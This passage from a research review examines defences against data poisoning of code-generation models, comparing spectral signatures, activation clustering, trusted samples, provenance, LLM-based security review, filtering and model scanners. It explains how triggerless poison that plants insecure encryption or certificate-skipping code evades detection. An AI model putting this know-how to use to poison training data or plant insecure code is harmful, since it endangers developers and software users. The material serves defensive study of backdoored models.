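Outlier detectors had done poorly on code before Improta's study. *You Autocomplete Me* tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on two code-completion models, a GPT-2-based model and an older recurrent network called Pythia. The attacks taught the models to suggest either an insecure encryption mode or an outdated version of a security protocol. Some attacks targeted a single repository or developer. The others affected everyone and needed no special text in the prompt, so they were close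 to triggerless poisoning. The table gives the results for these untargeted attacks.

| Model and insecure suggestion | Activation clustering: recall / false-positive rate | Spectral signatures: recall / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 86% / 81% | 80% / 83% |
| GPT-2, protocol version | 75% / 45% | 43% / 49% |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 100% / 88% | 39% / 55% |
| Pythia, protocol version | 100% / 34% | 98% / 21% |

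A detector with 80% recall is useless if it also flags 83% of clean files. Across eight tests, including those of attacks on chosen repositories, spectral signatures did no better than chance in six and much better in the two with Pythia and the protocol version. Activation clustering beat chance in all eight, though only barely in two.

Even the good results would be of limited practical use. At a contamination rate of 1%, a detector with 98% recall and a 21% false-positive rate would have a precision below 5%. The researchers also helped the defender by providing the attacker's own poisoned files to set up both detectors.

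How well an attack works does not seem to determine how easy it is to detect. Training on the poisoned data made the insecure encryption mode GPT-2's top suggestion in every test file, but neither detector could usefully separate the planted files from clean ones.

### Detection with triggers

The most successful detection experiments on code used poison with triggers. In Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's name-prediction models, the encoders read the poisoned code, including the trigger, rather than just a description. The detector removed 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker planted. Removing that many at random would have found 1.5% of the poison at a contamination rate of 1%, and 7.5% at 5%.

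Ranking samples by the encoder's output found at least 97% of the poison in 14 of 16 tests on the model that reads code as a sequence of tokens. In one of the two exceptions, the attacker varied the trigger and poisoned 1% of a Java dataset, and the ranking found only 3.9% of the poison. It found 99.9% when the attacker poisoned 5%.

For the model that reads syntax trees, the same method found between 0% and 32% of the poison in eight tests. Its lift never exceeded about 2.3, no better than Improta's results for CodeT5+. Recall rose to between 34% and 98% when the researchers used vectors that record which parts of the code the model draws on as it produces each word of the name. A trigger therefore makes high recall possible but doesn't guarantee it.

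### Tuning spectral signatures

Some of these failures may be due to poor detector settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) poisoned models that write short summaries of Python functions. They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code, code that varied at random, and changes adapted to each function. For each trigger and contamination rate, they tried 28 detector settings, varying the number of directions, the model that supplied the representations, and the share of samples removed.

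The usual setting uses ten directions and removes 1.5 times as many examples as are expected to be poisoned. The table shows how often the attack still worked after removal and retraining, first with the usual setting and then with the best one.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Random | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
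| Adapted | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

According to the paper, the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine cases, but the attack's success rate differs in only five. In some of these, the improvement was large. However, the best settings were found by measuring the attack's success, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

No single number of directions worked best at every poisoning rate. At 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 11% of the time on average when the detector used ten or more directions, and 98% of the time when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions was slightly better on average, but the differences were within the margin of error. To choose well, a defender would need to know roughly what the poisoning rate is.

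The choice of model also affected which samples the detector missed. With adapted triggers at 10%, the poisoned functions it missed using CodeBERT averaged 118 tokens, compared with 91 for those it found. With CodeT5, an earlier relative of CodeT5+, the missed functions averaged 41 tokens and the found ones 120. This again suggests that a function's length can hide the poison or make harmless code look suspicious.

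Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 directions instead of ten halved the attack's success rate, from 100% to 50% for the random trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted one. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test had very few cases.

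The study also found that recall was a poor guide to whether the defence worked, with a rank correlation of 0.31 between the two. A few remaining samples can be enough to keep a backdoor working. In one of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's tests, the attack still worked 32% of the time after the defence removed 96% of the poison.

Triggerless poison probably behaves differently, because it competes with secure code for the same task. If a task has 100 secure samples and 100 planted ones, a model that matches the frequencies in its data would write the insecure version half of the time. Removing half of the planted samples would reduce that to 33%, and removing 96% of them would reduce it to about 4%. Even a detector with moderate recall could therefore weaken a triggerless attack, provided it didn't also remove the secure samples for that task. Semgrep might remove some of them, since it flagged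 22% of secure counterparts. If it removed 62% of the planted samples and 22% of the secure ones, the insecure share would fall from 50% to 33%, compared with 28% if all the secure samples remained.

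## Information that makes poisoned samples separable

In the earlier example, 20% of the files that fetch web pages skip the certificate check, and the defender cannot tell from the dataset alone how many of those were planted. The defender needs other information, such as a sample of unpoisoned code, a record of each file's origin, a judgement about whether the code is secure, or the behaviour of a model trained on the data.

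### A trusted sample

A trusted sample gives the defender the natural rate p, and the excess of insecure files over p then determines the contamination rate ε. For example, if 11% of the trusted files skip the check, ε is 10.1%.

A small trusted sample gives only a rough answer. In this example, 100 trusted files would give a 95% confidence interval for ε of about 4% to 16%, and 1,000 files would narrow it to about 8% to 12%. Light poisoning requires many more. If the suspect dataset is much larger than the trusted sample, an excess of two standard deviations requires about

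4p / ((1−p)ε²)

trusted files. With p at 11%, that is about 50 files when ε is 10%, but about 5,000 when ε is 1%. These numbers are for a single task, so a defender who wants to check many tasks needs enough trusted files for each.

The trusted sample must be unpoisoned, but its files must also skip the check as often as ordinary code does. If somebody had already removed the insecure files from it, the estimated natural rate would be zero, and the estimate of ε would be 20% instead of 10.1%. A sample from unusually careful projects causes a smaller overestimate. If only 5% of their files skip the check, an unpoisoned dataset with a rate of 11% would seem to have a contamination rate of 6.3%.

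This rules out many convenient sources. Well-known projects may have lower natural rates of insecure code than the rest of GitHub, and if an archive predates the suspected attack, its rates may be outdated. Expert review doesn't solve the problem either, because an expert can judge whether a file is insecure but usually not whether someone planted it.

*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) points out that many defences against poisoning assume a clean reference set, although poisoned samples may slip into it. According to *SAGE*, the 2022 paper found that five such defences failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. The 2022 paper also tested five automatic ways of selecting clean images from a poisoned dataset. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

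Estimating ε with a simple count is less sensitive to planted files in the trusted set. If a share η of the trusted files for a task are planted, the estimate becomes (ε−η)/(1−η), so an η of 1% lowers it only from 10.1% to 9.2%. But if the trusted files are as contaminated as the dataset, which is likely if they come from the same public sources, the estimate is zero.

*SAGE* compares the remaining data with verified examples of both clean and poisoned samples, so it doesn't need a pure reference set. Investigations after an attack often produce examples of both. The comparison could work well if the planted code has a distinctive style, but it would not help if the attacker copied a natural pattern exactly, because planted and accidental examples would then have the same text.

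Nor does a trusted sample raise the limit on precision, which is still 51% in this example.

### Provenance

Provenance, the record of where a file came from, including its author, date and repository, can separate files whose text is identical. If all the planted files come from accounts less than a month old, but only 2% of the accidentally insecure ones do, then an insecure file from a new account has a 98% chance of being planted, and one from an older account has no chance. In terms of the earlier theory, D and W become distributions over code together with its origin, and the density ratio of a planted file rises from about 9 to about 450.

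The separation is weaker if the attacker's accounts look more like other people's. If half of the planted files came from older accounts, the chance that an insecure file was planted would be 96% for files from new accounts and 34% for files from older ones.

A defender rarely knows in advance which accounts to suspect, but can test whether the share of insecure samples rises sharply after some date or is unusually high in a few repositories. Either pattern can have an innocent cause. An author who omits a security check in 20 files may have copied the same lines 20 times, and a rise over time may come from a change in AI coding tools.

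Some dataset builders preserve a link to the original project. The Stack v2, a collection of over three billion files, draws on Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. The review by Wu and colleagues also lists Project CodeNet, with about 14 million programs, among datasets with metadata. Version histories can reveal flaws that are hard to see in the code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of data quality for code models, describes an audit of a training corpus that found 19,944 files whose newer versions fixed known vulnerabilities. Such an audit would miss a planted flaw that nobody has noticed, because no later version fixes it.

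Researchers often discard provenance when they prepare training data. Xia and Alalfi's datasets had only two columns, one for code and one for comments. Those columns are enough for training, but nobody could use them alone to trace a suspicious function to its source. Deduplication can also lose provenance, because keeping one copy of a file may erase the record of who else published it. Recording each file's origin is easy during data collection, but reconstructing it later may be impossible.

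Account information and repository popularity can mislead a dataset builder trying to identify poisoned code. Evertz and colleagues note that anyone can upload code to GitHub anonymously, and Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who inflates a repository's popularity so that developers include it in their training data. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) found that fake stars, which imitate the stars users give to repositories they like, surged in 2024. Most of them promoted short-lived repositories used for phishing and malware, not poisoned training data, but fake stars could also fool a dataset builder who selects repositories by star count.

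The accounts behind the fake stars had very simple activity patterns, which helped the researchers identify them. The history of the accounts associated with a repository may therefore be more informative than its star count. Provenance helps least when an attacker gets insecure code accepted into a respected project, because the planted code then has the same origin as clean code.

### Reviewing code for security

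A developer who only wants a secure model can check whether code is insecure without determining whether somebody planted it deliberately. In the example, a tool that flagged every file without the certificate check would have 51% precision as a poison detector but 100% precision as a detector of insecure code. However, the reviewer must still be able to tell insecure code from secure code that does the same job.

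Language models have struggled to tell vulnerable code from patched code when they see one function at a time. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven large models on C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix. A model got a pair right only if it flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the patched one. Across six benchmarks, the models got between 6% and 25% of pairs right. The table shows results for four of the models on the largest benchmark, with flag rates calculated from the published outcomes.

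| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 11% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51% | 45% | 10% |

If 20% of the functions for some task were insecure and the rest resembled the patched functions in this test, about 26% of Grok 4.3's alarms would be correct, compared with 20% for random flagging. The study also covered 61 smaller models. Of all 68 models, 64 gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than chance would explain, so the verdicts depended mostly on the code that the versions share. Semgrep separated Improta's samples better, flagging 62% of the insecure ones and 22% of their secure counterparts, but those were short Python snippets with well-known types of flaw.

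The benchmarks account for part of the problem. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and labels based on bug fixes are often wrong. But the models' written verdicts also fail to reflect information in their activations. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared six models' written verdicts with simple classifiers trained on each model's activations. The verdicts ranked the vulnerable version above its fix in 50% to 57% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Across a wider set of models, the classifiers typically ranked 78% of pairs correctly, even when the two versions had nearly the same length. The classifiers relied on code that the fix had added, and did little better than chance when the fix had removed code.

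Other tests also found many false alarms. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of secure functions, while a specialised security model wrongly flagged 9.7%. If 1% of a dataset were insecure, even the specialised model's precision would be only about 8%. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a detector made of several cooperating models, which caught 82% of vulnerable samples but also wrongly flagged 85% of safe ones. It often failed to distinguish between functions that differed only by a single validation call.

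A correct verdict may also be partly luck. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that 30% of the models' correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. A model reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code less than 30% of the time.

AI agents that can explore a whole project and test their suspicions do much better. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, collected results from real software:

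| System | Share of its assessed findings that were real |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with a published set of tools | 94.5% |

These figures measure the agents' precision. Their recall is unknown because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities they missed. An agent can also report nothing when it is unsure, whereas the single-function tests require a verdict on every function. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that running the software is an effective way to filter out false alarms.

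Many training samples are fragments that can't run without the rest of their project, so a developer who wants this kind of check needs to know which project each sample came from. The check is also expensive. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, asking GPT-5 mini about a short piece of code cost about a hundredth of a cent. At that price, one quick verdict on each of the 4.4 million functions in the 2025 study of The Stack would cost around $400, or several times as much if the functions are long. An agent that investigated each function in its original project would use far more tokens.

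### Training on filtered code

In that 2025 study, Improta and colleagues also tested whether filtering training data makes a model safer. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on all 4.4 million functions. They fine-tuned a second copy on the functions left after removing the 5.8% that had syntax errors or that Semgrep had flagged for any quality problem, including security issues. Each copy then wrote about 552,000 functions.

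| Measure | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with any quality problem | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Security issues found (approximate) | 5,030 | 2,760 |
| Programming problems solved in a separate test | 51% | 50% |

Filtering cut security issues by about 45%, and the small difference in problems solved was not statistically significant. Some of the remaining issues probably came from the original model, which had learned from unfiltered code and produced about 5,150 security issues on the same test before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore reduced the model's existing tendency to produce security issues but did not eliminate it.

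Semgrep both filtered the training data and graded the results. If it missed a type of flaw in the training data, it would miss the same flaw in the model's answers, so the true improvement may be smaller than 45%.

The comparison by Xia and Alalfi provides much weaker evidence, and the researchers themselves call it weak. They used only five prompts, and most answers were too flawed for them to judge their security. In one informative case, the model trained on unfiltered code built a database query that could let an attacker insert commands, while the other model used a safer form.

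Dropping 6% of a dataset seems to do little harm to general programming ability, but it may do more harm on tasks where security matters. In the earlier example of a task with 100 secure samples and 100 planted ones, a reviewer with GPT-5.2's flag rates would delete 177 of the 200 samples, leaving about 16 secure and 7 insecure. The insecure share would fall only from 50% to 30%. With Claude Opus 4.8's flag rates, it would fall to 39%. The separate test in the 2025 study covers general programming problems, so it would not detect a loss of secure examples for particular tasks.

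A developer could instead rewrite flagged code. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models fixed 80% to 84% of the real vulnerabilities tested. Rewriting would keep examples of each task in the dataset, but it might introduce mistakes into sound code.

A filter can't remove a flaw that its reviewer doesn't recognise. The detector in *Recall Without Discrimination* missed 18 of 100 vulnerable samples, including six with cryptographic flaws that took specialist knowledge to recognise and five with flaws that depended on several files. Even years of expert review can miss serious flaws. In software where they could determine a bug's age, Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as common in 2026 as in 2025.

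A trusted sample has an advantage here because it lets a defender notice an unusual increase in some pattern without knowing that the pattern is dangerous. But the defender can detect only patterns that their records capture, and many harmless patterns will also differ between the two sets of code.

### Scanning the trained model

A developer may have a finished model but not its training data. CodeScan, the scanner by Yan and colleagues that first appeared in March 2026, needs only to send prompts to a model and read its answers. It relies on the tendency of a poisoned model to complete the planted code once it has written the first token. For each type of weakness that the defender wants to check, the scanner works as follows:

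1. Take 20 ordinary prompts, each cut off just before the code that matters for security.
2. Add the same token to the end of every prompt and let the model continue for up to 60 tokens.
3. Compare the structure of the answers line by line, ignoring names and constants, and group similar answers.
4. If one or two structures dominate, extract the shared code and ask GPT-5 mini whether it contains the chosen weakness.
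5. If it does, report the model as poisoned. Otherwise, repeat with the next token in the vocabulary.

The method compares the structure of the code because a model may write the same planted code with different variable names. It also checks for a weakness because clean models produce repetitive code too, such as a list of the months. A simpler version that sent every set of answers to GPT-5 mini averaged nearly three hours per scan, compared with about 58 minutes for the full method.

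The researchers tested the scanner on triggerless models too. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged all 42 triggerless models with about 7 billion parameters and recovered the right kind of vulnerability in 41.

In another test, on one model family and one weakness, the researchers varied the share of triggerless poison from 0.175% to 4.2% of 80,000 training samples. The scanner recovered the planted pattern even at poisoning rates where the model rarely produced insecure code by itself.

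The main tests covered three types of weakness, all named in advance, and two smaller tests covered path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) and unsafe deserialization. The scanner can't determine whether a learned pattern came from an attacker or from many careless programmers, and it doesn't identify any training samples. But it does recover the pattern, so a developer who also has the training data could count how often the pattern appears there and compare the count with a trusted sample.

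### Influence functions and batches of prompts

CodeSIFT, a method from *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, August 2026), examines the prompts that users send to a finished model. It aims to detect prompts that lead the model to write insecure code, without specifying the type of flaw in advance. It uses influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how much a fitted model would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

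For each prompt, the method lets the model write an answer z and calculates a score:

size of H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on its answer, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current parameters. The score is large if the model would have to change a lot to fit the answer. The method then tests whether the average score for a batch of prompts is higher than the average for a reference set of harmless ones.

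The researchers wrote 400 malicious prompts and 400 harmless ones, and tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On prompts about authentication and access control, the AUROC was between about 0.6 and 0.85 when malicious prompts made up the smallest share of the batch, and close to 1 when they made up 40% to 50%. On prompts about cloud systems and networks, it peaked between 0.88 and 0.98. The false-positive rate stayed close to the chosen level, which ranged from 1% to 9%. Semgrep and Bandit gave inconsistent results on the same models' answers and sometimes did worse than guessing.

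These results don't apply to triggerless poisoning, which puts insecure code in the training data and needs no unusual prompts. A poisoned model would give insecure answers to ordinary requests, and because it had already learned those answers, training on them again might change it little. The scores could therefore be low where the attack had worked. The method also evaluates a batch as a whole and doesn't identify which prompts are malicious.

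Quinzan and colleagues cite earlier work that used influence functions to find mislabelled or adversarial training examples. A developer who found an insecure answer from the model could use them to look for the training samples that made that answer more likely. This search might find the planted samples, but it should also find accidentally insecure samples with the same text, because identical samples have the same influence on the model.
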